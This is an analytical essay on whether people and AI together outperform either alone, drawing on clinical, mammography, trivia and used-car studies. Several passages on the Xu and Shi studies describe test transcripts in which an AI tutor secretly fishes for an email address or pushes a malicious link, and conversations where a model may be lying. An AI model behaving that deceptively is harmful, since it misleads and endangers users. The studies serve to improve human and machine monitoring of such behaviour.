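The theorem nearly restates the definition of complementarity, and it doesn't explain how anyone recognises a machine's error. But a hospital can use it to decide what to count, since neither overall accuracy nor the share of advice that doctors follow is enough.

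Campagner and colleagues then applied this to seven sets of medical data. In each, clinicians gave their own answer, saw an answer from a real or simulated AI, and made a final decision. In three of the seven, the clinician and AI together did better than either alone. Two of the data sets, both using a simulated AI, come from a European project in which clinicians judged 30 cases of either ulcerative colitis or possible bleeding in the bowel.

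| | Colitis | Bleeding |
|---|---|---|
| Person rightly overruled the machine | 494 | 410 |
| Person wrongly overruled the machine | 345 | 649 |
| Person rightly gave way to the machine | 174 | 376 |
| Person wrongly gave way to the machine | 141 | 75 |
| Accuracy of people alone | 83% | 73% |
| Accuracy of the machine alone | 80% | 83% |
| Accuracy together | 84% | 78% |

In the colitis study, both conditions held, and people working with the machine did slightly better than people alone, with a net gain of 70 correct decisions out of 4,336. Of these, 33 came from cases where the person and the machine had disagreed. People switched to the machine's answer rightly 174 times and wrongly 141 times, a difference that could be due to chance. The other 37 came from cases where the two had agreed. People abandoned a shared wrong answer 52 times and a shared right one 15 times. The machine's advice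 can't have pointed them to the new answer, so perhaps they noticed something on a second look.

In the bleeding study, the machine improved people's decisions by five percentage points, but people made the machine's decisions worse by about the same amount.

### Did a strong machine discourage correction?

Campagner and colleagues explain such failures as a "dominance trap", in which a machine that is much better than its users can prevent complementarity by "eroding human corrective intervention". They warn that people may come to rely on it too much and stop looking for its mistakes.

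The counts from the bleeding study don't fit that explanation. People gave way to wrong advice only 75 times, but rejected right advice 649 times. When they disagreed with the machine and it was wrong, they kept their own answer in 85% of cases, compared with 78% in the colitis study. They were still correcting the machine, but they overruled it too often, including in 63% of the disagreements where it was right.

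People behaved quite similarly in the colitis study, where they rejected the machine's advice in 66% of the disagreements in which it was right. The main difference between the studies was how often the machine was right when the two disagreed, which was 45% of the time in the colitis study and 68% in the bleeding study. If the machine in the bleeding study had been right in only 45% of disagreements, and people had rejected its right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, they would have overruled it rightly about 700 times and wrongly about 430 times. They would therefore have corrected more mistakes than they introduced.

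The other three data sets without complementarity show the same pattern. With knee scans, people rejected right advice 238 times and gave way to wrong advice 21 times. The figures were 102 and 12 for heart traces, and 350 and 61 for lesions of the small bowel. In a study of colorectal lesions that used a real AI tool, people gave way to wrong advice more often (540 times) than they rejected right advice (251 times). But they also rightly gave way 827 times, so the advice improved their accuracy overall. The pair was right in 80% of cases, compared with 77% for people alone and 73% for the tool alone.

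A better machine is harder for people to correct, because it is wrong in fewer of their disagreements and they have to be more selective about overruling it. At the rate people in the bleeding study caught the machine's errors, they could have rejected at most 40% of its right advice before doing more harm than good. Campagner and colleagues recommend keeping people actively involved and slowing them down, for instance by having them answer before they see the machine's advice. But the people in the bleeding study already answered first, and this may have made them cling to their initial answers. They would have done better if they had overruled the machine less often or had some way of recognising when it was right.

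These results may not apply to clinics where people see the machine's answer first, since they have no answer of their own to defend. Over-reliance may well be more common there.

### Machines that make human mistakes

If different errors are useful, a developer might build a machine that is strong where people are weak. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, tested how people respond to such machines and found a drawback. About 300 people first predicted whether defendants would reoffend, whether speed daters wanted to meet again, and whether people in photographs were over 21. The researchers used these answers to create decision aids that were equally accurate but made different errors. One kind was wrong only on the questions that people found hardest, another only on the easiest, and a third at random.

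Nearly 600 other people then answered the questions with one of the aids. They answered each question before and after seeing the advice, and practised on 25 questions for which they learned the right answers. When the aid disagreed with them, they took its advice 43% of the time if it made human-like errors, but only 26% if its errors were the opposite of theirs. They also thought the human-like aid was more accurate, useful and predictable. People in the art-auction experiment showed a similar preference when they sided with the robot that reasoned illogically.

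Grgić-Hlača and colleagues argue that human-like errors in a decision aid can be an advantage when it is important that people accept a particular piece of advice. Such errors also limit the harm in the worst case, in which people take all of the aid's wrong advice and none of its right advice. People would then lose less with an aid that errs where they would have been wrong anyway.

The aids with opposite errors disagreed with people more often than the other aids did, in 57% of answers compared with 26%, so they changed more answers overall even though people took a smaller share of their advice. They also raised people's accuracy slightly more, but fell further short of the improvement they could have achieved, because people rejected so much of their correct advice.

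The experiment gave no evidence that human-like errors help people tell good advice from bad, and its estimates suggest the reverse. When a human-like aid disagreed with people, they took about 47% of its right advice and 34% of its wrong advice. When the opposite kind of aid disagreed with them, they took about 36% and 12%. This makes sense, because the second aid was wrong only on easy questions, where most people already knew the answer.

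The researchers designed these aids to be extremes, and a real machine's errors would probably lie between them. Most participants also had no professional experience of making such decisions. A radiologist might learn over several years which of a machine's odd suggestions are worth checking, whereas these participants had 25 practice questions.

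## Whether people and machines together beat the better of the two

A hospital that gives its doctors a machine's advice can compare their results with those of the doctors alone, or with those of whichever does better alone, the doctors or the machine. The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions. In the bleeding study described earlier, clinicians did better with the machine's advice than without it, but worse than the machine alone.

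If a person has to make the decision, perhaps because the law requires it, comparing the person and machine together with the person alone shows whether the machine is worth having. If a hospital could also let the machine decide alone, it needs to know whether the two together are more accurate than the better of the two, because otherwise using the better one alone would be at least as accurate.

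### Experiments up to 2023

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, made both comparisons across the published research. They found 74 papers that reported results for people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, cover 106 experiments and give 370 separate results.

Some of these experiments measured accuracy and others measured errors or quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results to a common scale, Hedges' g. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary), with a small correction for small samples. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

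| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

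On that test, the average pair would score 6.4 points more than the person alone and 2.3 points less than the better of the person and the machine. But the results varied widely, and only about 2% of the variation was due to chance, so the average is a poor predictor of how any particular pair would do.

Whether the person or the AI was better alone made a large difference to whether the two together beat the better one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. They identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either managed alone. Having the AI's help and following it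 at random could not have raised the bird score above 81%, so the improvement required good judgement about when to trust it. The hotel score could have been reached without such judgement, since following the AI at random in about 78% of cases would also give 69%.

However, part of the pattern comes from the comparison itself. Where the person is better alone, the pair only has to beat the person's solo performance, which AI advice usually helps people do. Where the AI was better alone, it helped people more (a g of 0.74, compared with 0.46 where the person was better), but the pairs fell short because they had to beat the AI's solo performance, which was higher than the person's.

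The gain in creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, could be due to chance, though the difference between creation and decision tasks probably isn't. Kahn (2025), in *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?*, describes later, less encouraging evidence from business professors at New York University and Emory University, who studied beauty advertisements. Advertisements made entirely by AI raised the click rate by 19%, while those made by people and then edited by AI did worse than those made by people alone. The professors didn't test having people edit the AI's work.

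In over 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Adding explanations or showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference. The studies they examined predate all of today's leading models. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that many of these studies used simple systems that sorted items into categories, so the average may not describe people who work with current models.

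### Little chance to learn

Most participants in these experiments had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 papers. In the typical experiment, participants made about 30 decisions in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether they had been right. Only 10 of the papers included groups that received such feedback, and these account for 98 of the 370 results.

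Berger and colleagues then again compared the human-machine pair with the better of the two alone, separating the results by whether people had feedback. The ranges in brackets are 95% credible intervals, which show how uncertain each estimate is.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All results | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Results where the AI explained its answers | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

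The clearest figure is the loss when people saw explanations but got no feedback. This fits the earlier finding that explanations make people accept more of a machine's answers, right or wrong. People who are never told which answers were right can't learn which explanations to trust.

The evidence that feedback produces a gain is much weaker. Only 24 results come from groups with both feedback and explanations, and the interval includes a loss. None of the studies compared participants who were given feedback with participants who were not, so the studies with feedback may have had better results for some other reason. Berger and colleagues checked a dozen possible reasons, such as the type of task, and the direction of the effect stayed the same each time. They still call for experiments that vary the opportunity to learn.

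An analysis of how people changed during three of the studies found that participants learned to follow a more accurate AI when they had useful signals to go by. This would bring the pair closer to the AI's accuracy, but to exceed it people would also have to learn which of its answers to reject.

Berger and colleagues conclude that the research underestimates what people and AI could achieve together. That is plausible for jobs where people soon discover their mistakes, but where they rarely do, as in the biopsy decisions described earlier, the experiments without feedback may be more realistic.

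### What a perfect referee could gain

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and 420 people on questions about facts, long texts, science and logic. The model and the people also read transcripts of an AI assistant at work and judged whether it was behaving suspiciously. For each question, the researchers took the most common answer among three people and the most common answer among 20 runs of the model.

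On 952 test questions, people were right 49.9% of the time and the model 68.9%. The researchers then tried several rules for choosing between the two answers based on each side's confidence. The best rules reached 69.3%, about four more right answers than the model alone. This is no real evidence of a gain, because the study was far too small to detect such a difference and the researchers picked the best of several results.

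People were right where the model was wrong on 8.9% of the questions. A perfect referee, who always picked the right answer if either side had it, would therefore have scored 68.9 + 8.9 = 77.8%. The other shares follow from the same figures:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 41% | 9% | 50% |
| People wrong | 28% | 22% | 50% |
| Total | 69% | 31% | 100% |

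The best rules achieved less than a twentieth of the possible gain. When only the person or only the model was right, it was the model about three times out of four, so a rule that favours people has to be very selective.

### Why confidence did not find the errors

The rules passed a question to people when the model was unsure of its answer. But low confidence often means a question is hard, and many questions that were hard for the model were hard for people too. On the 122 test questions where the model was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and people were right 35.2% of the time, so handing all of these questions to people would have slightly lowered accuracy.

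The model was also confident about many of its wrong answers. In the transcripts where an AI assistant might be deceiving someone, its confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only about half the time, which is no better than chance. On its least confident questions from all the tasks, it was higher 81% of the time. Adjusting the confidence scores can't solve this, because scores that are the same for right and wrong answers can't be used to tell them apart.

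People also had the most to add on these transcripts. In one set, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get users to do something unsafe. People judged 83.3% of these transcripts correctly and the model 81.7%, but their errors hardly overlapped. People noticed when the tutor was fishing for a researcher's email address, while the model detected suspicious links presented as teaching material.

### Showing people the model's top two answers

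For the 122 low-confidence questions, Xu and colleagues also showed some people the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%.

| | People alone | People who saw two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Model wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% |

Most of the improvement came from people adopting the model's right answers. Accuracy rose less on questions the model got wrong, and that rise could be due to chance. People took the model's suggestion on those questions 61% of the time, which Xu and colleagues interpret as over-reliance. But they were at least as accurate there as people who saw no suggestions, so the advice did no measurable harm, though it didn't help them notice the model's errors.

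In another arrangement, the model split each question into smaller ones, and people answered those on which it had low confidence. This seemed to help with questions that required several separate facts, but it failed on all 17 deception transcripts. In one of them, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The model produced ten questions about gardening, including how to remove weeds and how to keep cats away, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

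The participants were not experts, and specialists might have corrected more of the model's mistakes on the science questions. The researchers also let people use the internet and other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely only on AI. Some answers from "people alone" may therefore have come partly from AI, which would make human errors look more like the model's and reduce the possible gain from combining the two.

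### Clinicians with language models

Medicine has more direct evidence from professional work, but very little about current models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies published up to June 2025 that compared clinicians with and without a language model. They found ten that met their standards, but could use only two or three of them for each average.

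In two studies of diagnosis and interpretation, clinicians with a model were right 1.59 times as often as those without, but the confidence interval, from 0.08 to 32.74, is too wide to show whether the model helped or hurt. In two other studies, which scored diagnosis and treatment plans together, the model raised scores by 4.9 percentage points. This gain is statistically significant, but Wang and colleagues calculate that the effect in a new setting could plausibly range from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41.

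The models didn't save time overall. They improved the quality of medical documents, but about 26% to 36% contained factual errors, which could easily cancel the benefit if nobody caught them.

These averages compare clinicians who had a model with clinicians who did not. Some of the studies also tested the model alone, and in those the clinician and model together did not always beat it. Kahn describes one study in which doctors and ChatGPT together did better than either alone, but only when the doctors gave the second opinion. So there is no general answer yet for medicine, and the results probably depend heavily on the task and how the clinicians used the model.

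### Breast-screening trials

Breast screening provides much stronger evidence. In many programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, although only a small fraction of women have cancer. MASAI, a large randomised trial in Sweden, tested whether AI could take over some of this work. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software sent low-risk and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two. It also gave radiologists advice on the scans they read.

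*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the trial's final results. The trial randomised 105,934 women, half to AI-supported reading and half to standard reading by two radiologists.

| | Two radiologists | Radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
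| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI-supported group also needed 44% less reading by radiologists, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the research.

An interval cancer is one found after a clear screening result and before the next screening. Radiologists missed some of these cancers at screening, and others grew later. The interval cancer rate is an important check because finding more cancers at screening does little good if the extra ones would never have caused harm. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports rates that amount to about 82 women with interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. The difference could be due to chance, but the researchers had set out to show only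 that AI support did not lead to appreciably more interval cancers, and they succeeded.

In the MASAI trial, radiologists working with AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists working without it, with less work and no more false alarms. Beating two radiologists is a harder test than beating one. But no group in the trial had its scans read by AI alone, so the trial can't show whether radiologists and AI together did better than AI alone.

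Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer because radiologists and an AI read the same scans, which let the researchers compare combinations of them. According to the same review, one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and the AI alone found 2% fewer than two radiologists. One radiologist with AI therefore found about 6% more cancers than the AI alone.

These figures cover only the cancers found, so they don't show whether the pair was better overall. If either reader can flag a scan, a pair will usually find more cancers than one reader, but it will also tend to flag more healthy women. Radiologists also discussed flagged scans at a meeting, so even the "AI alone" results involved human judgement.

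An even larger trial, EDITH, began in England in November 2026. It is due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). At least one radiologist will still read every scan, according to 张's *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a University of Cambridge statement. EDITH should therefore show whether AI can safely replace one of the two radiologists, but it won't test replacing both.

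### Does the room for correction shrink as models improve?

A more accurate machine leaves people less to correct. Xu and colleagues dropped one set of factual questions from their comparison because GPT-5-mini answered 98.3% of them correctly. Even a perfect referee could have raised accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* shows a similar change in mammography. An older version of one program gave its highest risk score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and a newer version did so for 93.5%. The share rated lower, which a radiologist might therefore have to catch, fell by half, from 12.9% to 6.5%. This is only a rough measure of the room for correction, because a top score isn't a decision to call a woman back. The newer version was no better at recognising interval cancers, which radiologists had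 missed. Both versions gave their highest score to about 45% of them.

Human corrections can be worthwhile even if they are rare. Britain screens about 2.1 million women a year, so if radiologists corrected a machine in only one case in 10,000, the corrections would affect 210 women a year.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) followed up Xu and colleagues' study using newer models from Anthropic and Google. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions, possibly unsafe plans for AI agents, and conversations in which a model might be lying. The table compares their results with the earlier ones. "Errors people got right" is the share of items the model got wrong that people alone got right.

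| | Xu: GPT-5-mini | Shi: Claude Sonnet | Shi: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 49.9% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Model alone | 68.9% | 65.3% | 63.4% |
| People right, model wrong | 8.9% | 12.7% | 13.2% |
| Perfect referee | 77.8% | 78.0% | 76.6% |
| Errors people got right | 29% | 37% | 36% |

The room for correction was larger with the newer models, but Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which a model scored below 70%, to study cases where people could still help. The result therefore doesn't mean that the room for correction grows as models improve. Both studies show that people can correct many errors on tasks that are difficult for models, but not how common such tasks are in everyday use. Their share is probably falling.

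People could also add more to a model's answers than a second model could. If the correct answer were always chosen whenever either member of a pair gave it, a person and a model together would have been right on 78% to 79% of the test items, compared with 75% for the two models. This fits the earlier evidence that two programs tend to share more errors than a person and a program do.

Yet none of the methods Shi and colleagues tried turned this into a consistent gain. They tested 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and type of assistance. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination afterwards, the result was on average 0.3 percentage points worse than the better of the person and the model. Choosing by the content of the question found more of the cases where people were right, but also overruled more of the model's right answers.

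Useful corrections became rarer when people had the model's help. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% when they saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet and 64.5% when Gemini split the task into parts. They did better on the items that the model got right but worse on those it got wrong. On Sonnet's errors, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, which cut the share of all items that people got right and Sonnet got wrong from 12.7% to about 7%. On Gemini's errors, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

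In Xu and colleagues' study, by contrast, seeing the model's answers did not reduce people's accuracy on the questions it got wrong. The model had low confidence on all of those questions, so fewer people may have known the right answer to begin with. Shi and colleagues also caution that their comparison wasn't designed to prove that the help caused the decline. The models that helped people had no web search, although the models answering alone had it for two of the task sets. On one of those sets, accuracy fell by 26 points when people saw Sonnet's suggestions, so part of the overall decline may come from poor suggestions.

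Margondai and colleagues argue that people still have an advantage in some work, including long projects, unfamiliar problems and physical tasks. In one comparison they cite, AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but half as high when both had 32 hours. These advantages can shrink quickly. In 2023, people scored 92% on GAIA, a test whose questions are conceptually simple for humans, while GPT-4 with add-on tools scored 15%, but Margondai and colleagues note that AI agents have since improved substantially.

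### Is beating both the right yardstick?

A person and a machine pass the test of complementarity if together they do better than the better of the two alone, however accurate they are. If a machine never makes a mistake on a task, a person who always follows it won't either, but the pair fails the test because it can't beat the machine. If a person and a machine are each right in 55% of cases and together are right in 60%, they pass, although few patients would want a diagnosis from a pair that is wrong in 40% of cases.

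Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, use the example of the perfect machine to argue that beating both the human and the machine is neither necessary nor sufficient for good decisions. They start from reliabilism, the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives true results. On this view, a patient is justified in accepting a diagnosis if the doctor and machine together form a reliable process for that kind of case. A record of beating both the doctor alone and the machine alone is evidence of reliability, but other evidence matters too, such as tests of the process on similar patients, training that teaches the doctor to recognise the machine's typical errors, and new checks of the results after each software update.

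They raise four objections to using complementarity as the only standard:

- It has no well-developed theory behind it to explain how two judgements should combine.
- It requires knowing the right answers, so it can describe past decisions but can't tell a doctor whom to believe about the next patient.
- It measures only relative accuracy, and a good average can hide worse results for some groups of patients.
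- It ignores how large the gain is and what it costs in time, effort and training.

The objection about past decisions applies to almost any measure of accuracy, and a good record is still a sensible reason to expect good results in similar cases. The objection about relative accuracy is more serious, but it doesn't make the comparison useless. A patient deciding whether to accept a diagnosis needs to know how often the process is right, while a hospital deciding whether to pay for both a doctor and a machine also needs to know how often each would be right alone.

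Cost can change that decision even when the pair is more accurate. Xu and colleagues paid people £15 an hour, and each answer took about three minutes, so three people's answers to one question cost about £2.20. If people answered every question, as they did in the study, and the gain of 0.4 percentage points were real, 1,000 questions would cost about £2,200 and yield four more right answers, at roughly £560 each. That price would be worth paying to catch a missed cancer but not to correct a trivia answer. Asking people only when the model's confidence is low would cost much less, but it would miss the errors the model makes with high confidence.

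## Ways to arrange a decision so that each side corrects the other

One way to divide a decision between a person and a machine is to send the person only the questions where the machine's confidence is low. Other arrangements change when the person sees the machine's advice, who settles a disagreement, or what the person learns afterwards.

| Arrangement | What goes in | Who decides | What to measure | How it fails |
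|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferral | The machine's answer and its confidence | The machine when sure, otherwise a person | Each side's accuracy on the cases it gets | The machine is confidently wrong, or the person finds the same cases hard |
| Person answers first | Two separate answers | The person | Changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong | People cling to their first answer |
| Following the more confident side | Two answers, each with a confidence | A fixed rule | Accuracy when the two disagree | One side overstates its confidence |
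| More detailed advice | The machine's separate findings | The person | How often people follow right and wrong advice | People follow more of both |
| Forced reflection | The advice, after a delay or a task | The person | Both kinds of error, and the time taken | People reject more right advice too |
| Outcome feedback | Results of earlier decisions | The person | Whether people get better at spotting wrong advice | Results come late or never |
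| Extra effort on doubtful cases | A quick answer and a measure of doubt | The machine, or a person it calls | Accuracy gained, and its cost | Confident errors get no extra effort |

### Letting the machine keep the cases it is sure of

Deferral is a rule by which the machine decides some cases and passes the rest to a person. If the person doesn't see the machine's answer to the cases passed on, they can't over-rely on it. The designer has to choose a threshold, the level of confidence below which the machine gives up a case. Here is how a machine and a person might do on the same 1,000 cases:

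| Machine's confidence | Cases | Machine right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 500 | 495 | 460 |
| 90% | 300 | 270 | 255 |
| 70% | 120 | 84 | 96 |
| 55% | 80 | 44 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 893 | 871 |

With a threshold of 80%, the machine decides the 800 cases in the top two rows and the person decides the other 200. Together they get 765 + 156 = 921 right, more than either would alone. The total falls to 909 with a threshold of 60%, because the machine keeps cases that the person would judge better, and to 906 with a threshold of 95%, because the person takes over cases that the machine would judge better.

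The person's time also has a cost. If the machine is right with probability p on a certain kind of case, the person is right with probability h, a wrong decision costs L and the person's opinion costs c, then passing the case on pays when

(h − p) × L > c

An opinion that costs £2.50 is worth buying in the 70% row if a wrong decision costs more than £25, and in the 55% row if a wrong decision costs more than £12.50. In the top two rows, even a free opinion would do harm.

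The calculation assumes that the person does better than the machine on the cases it finds hard. If the person got only 76 and 42 right in the last two rows, the total would be 883, fewer than the machine gets alone. Xu and colleagues' attempt at routing questions to people failed largely for this reason. Routing also leaves the machine's confident errors uncorrected, because no person looks at those cases. At the 80% threshold, they account for 35 of the 79 remaining errors.

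New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which covers people for injuries regardless of fault, planned a one-sided kind of deferral in 2018. It received about 2 million claims a year and accepted about 96% of them. A program trained on 12 million earlier claims would estimate the probability that the corporation should accept a new claim, and accept it if the probability was high enough. A second model would estimate the complexity of the remaining claims, and the program would accept the simple ones too. Staff would handle the rest. Since the program couldn't decline claims, it couldn't wrongly deny an injured person cover, though its errors could cost the corporation money.

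People can also decide in advance when a machine may act alone. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied this in a trivia tournament with 23 experienced players in nine teams. Each team had two AI teammates, which could interrupt a question and answer it without asking anyone. A wrong answer could cost points and shut the team out of the question, so teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game. One AI interrupted a question about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The right answer was Christ, and the team muted the AI at once.

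The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on. But teams chose the best moment to mute only 9% of the time. They muted too late in 73% of cases, often after the AI had lost them points, and too early in the other 18%. The late decisions don't necessarily show poor judgement, because the best moment is clear only in hindsight and a team needs to see some mistakes before it can tell whether an AI is bad or just unlucky.

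### Answering before seeing the advice

A person who answers before seeing the machine's answer has to look at the evidence and can't just adopt what the machine says. A record of these first answers also shows whether the person is right more often than wrong when overruling the machine, which is the test of human correction.

The tournament used this arrangement in its second phase. Each team agreed on an answer, then saw its two AIs' answers, confidence and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The first answers were right 42.8% of the time and the final ones 81.7%. Always picking the better of the two AIs' answers would have scored 77.6%. Teams kept 98% of their correct first answers.

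These results are very good, but several features of the game helped. The question writers looked for questions on which people and AI would have different weaknesses. First answers earned no points, so teams may not have tried very hard, and in about half of cases they had no first answer or weren't confident in it. The AIs used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are far behind the current ones. No team saw the AIs' answers first, so we can't tell from the tournament how much answering first helped.

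The arrangement fails when people defend what they have already said, as the clinicians in the bleeding study may have done. In the tournament, the danger was greatest when one AI made the same mistake as the team. Teams then failed to adopt the other AI's right answer 64.5% of the time. Someone who wants an independent second opinion should therefore be as careful with a machine that agrees as with one that disagrees, particularly when two machines use similar models and may make the same errors.

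### Following the more confident side

When a person and a machine disagree, a fixed rule can select the more confident one's answer. Suppose each is sure half the time, independently of the other, and is right 90% of the time when sure and 60% when unsure, or 75% overall. If they follow the surer one and toss a coin when they are equally sure, they are right 82.5% of the time. But if one of them claims 99% confidence in everything, the rule always selects that one's answer, and the pair does no better than that one alone.

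Bhattacharyya, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Towards Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Robotics*, first tested the rule of taking the more confident judge's choice on pairs of people. A hundred participants drove two simulated robots through a narrow gap for six seconds each. Both robots responded to the controls with a delay, and the participants said which delay was shorter and rated their confidence on a four-level scale. The rule gave better results than relying on the better member of the pair alone. This advantage disappeared when both people's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

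The task may have suited the rule of following the more confident person. It became harder after two right answers in a row and easier after a wrong one, which tends to keep everyone at about 71% right whatever their skill. The rule is much riskier when one person is far better than the other, because a poor decider can be just as confident as a good one.

A later experiment replaced the second person with an AI. In *Is Confidence All You Need?*, Nguyen, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) had 100 people choose between two simulated robots with help from an AI that stated its confidence. People often settled disagreements with the AI badly, and following the more confident side significantly improved the joint decisions (p < 0.001), though the p-value doesn't measure how large the improvement was. An AI whose confidence matched its accuracy could lead to better decisions, while a badly calibrated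 one was more likely to lead people to abandon right answers.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments found no benefit from showing people a machine's confidence because the person still made the final decision and didn't always choose the more confident answer. A rule that selects the more confident answer avoids that problem, but it also overrules the person in cases where they know something the machine doesn't.

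When teams in the tournament went by the AIs' stated confidence, they were right only 52.3% of the time. This figure rests on few cases, since teams gave confidence as their reason in about 2% of decisions. The 16 AIs came from different developers, and 90% from one didn't mean the same as 90% from another. Peng and colleagues proved that going by confidence isn't safe in every situation, even when both sides are perfectly calibrated. Anyone who wants to use such a rule should therefore first test it on past disagreements of the same kind.

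### Showing people more of the machine's findings

Designers more often leave the decision to the person and try to give them more information. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* is the clearest warning about this approach. In the experiment, published in November 2026, 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether the prices in used-car listings were reasonable. Three car experts had supplied the correct answers. In separate runs, the AI model GPT-5.1 assessed the photographs, the technical details, and both together. All participants saw the overall advice, which was right 75% of the time, and half also saw the separate verdicts on the photographs and the details.

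Across all groups, people overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials. They overrode right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. Overriding the same number of trials at random would have given 22.9% and 7.6%, so people were only slightly better than chance at telling right advice from wrong.

The researchers had hoped that a conflict between the photographs and the details would make people more careful. It didn't, but agreement between them made people less careful:

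| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts agree, only overall advice shown | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Verdicts agree, all verdicts shown | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Verdicts conflict, only overall advice shown | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Verdicts conflict, all verdicts shown | 69.4% | 46.7% |

The researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was 75% accurate whether or not its verdicts agreed. Participants took two verdicts from the same model as confirmation of each other, much as the police in the Dillon case took a witness's choice as confirmation of the software's.

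When the verdicts agreed, the fuller display raised accuracy from 62.5% to about 66%, because people followed the AI more and it was usually right. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had behaved the same way, the fuller display would have lowered accuracy from about 54% to 52.5%. A company that had a good model and measured only accuracy would wrongly conclude that the display helped people judge, and would discover the mistake when the model handled some cases badly.

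The participants received a fixed fee, never learned which of their answers were right, and weren't professional car dealers. People who knew more about cars were somewhat more likely to override wrong advice, so a dealer might have made better use of the separate verdicts. In many real products, conflicting verdicts do predict errors, and people who discovered this might learn to treat them as a warning.

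### Making people stop and think

In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues tested designs meant to keep people from quickly accepting a machine's answer. The designs made people wait for the advice, ask for it, or decide before seeing it. They reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation, but they took more effort, and people liked the most effective ones least. An employer who introduced them would probably have to stop staff from bypassing them.

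Reducing over-reliance doesn't necessarily improve decisions. In the later tests by Bo and colleagues, ways to make people more careful reduced over-reliance without making reliance more appropriate. Forced reflection may often make people less likely to follow advice whether it is right or wrong, the opposite of the fuller display's effect. In the car experiment, about two in three overrides were mistakes. If a pause had led to ten more overrides in the same proportion, about seven would have introduced an error and three would have corrected one.

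A pause should help more when the person is at least as accurate as the machine, or has something specific to check while waiting. Every participant in the car experiment had to look at each listing for at least 20 seconds, and most of their overrides were still wrong. Since nobody could answer faster, the experiment doesn't show what effect the wait had. But an ordinary buyer who looks at the same photographs for 20 more seconds may not find any new reason to doubt the advice.

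### Letting people learn where the machine fails

Outcome feedback shows people, after each decision, what the machine advised, what they decided and which was right. Most of these experiments withheld this information. Berger and colleagues' re-analysis suggests that such feedback helps, though without a direct comparison.

The tournament teams had such feedback, and they improved. When their two AIs disagreed, they picked the right one 27.1% of the time at the start and 75.0% by the end. They were given no information about the AIs beforehand, but came to choose the better ones as teammates. Some of the improvement may have another cause, because the topics differed between rounds and teams could change their AIs from one round to the next.

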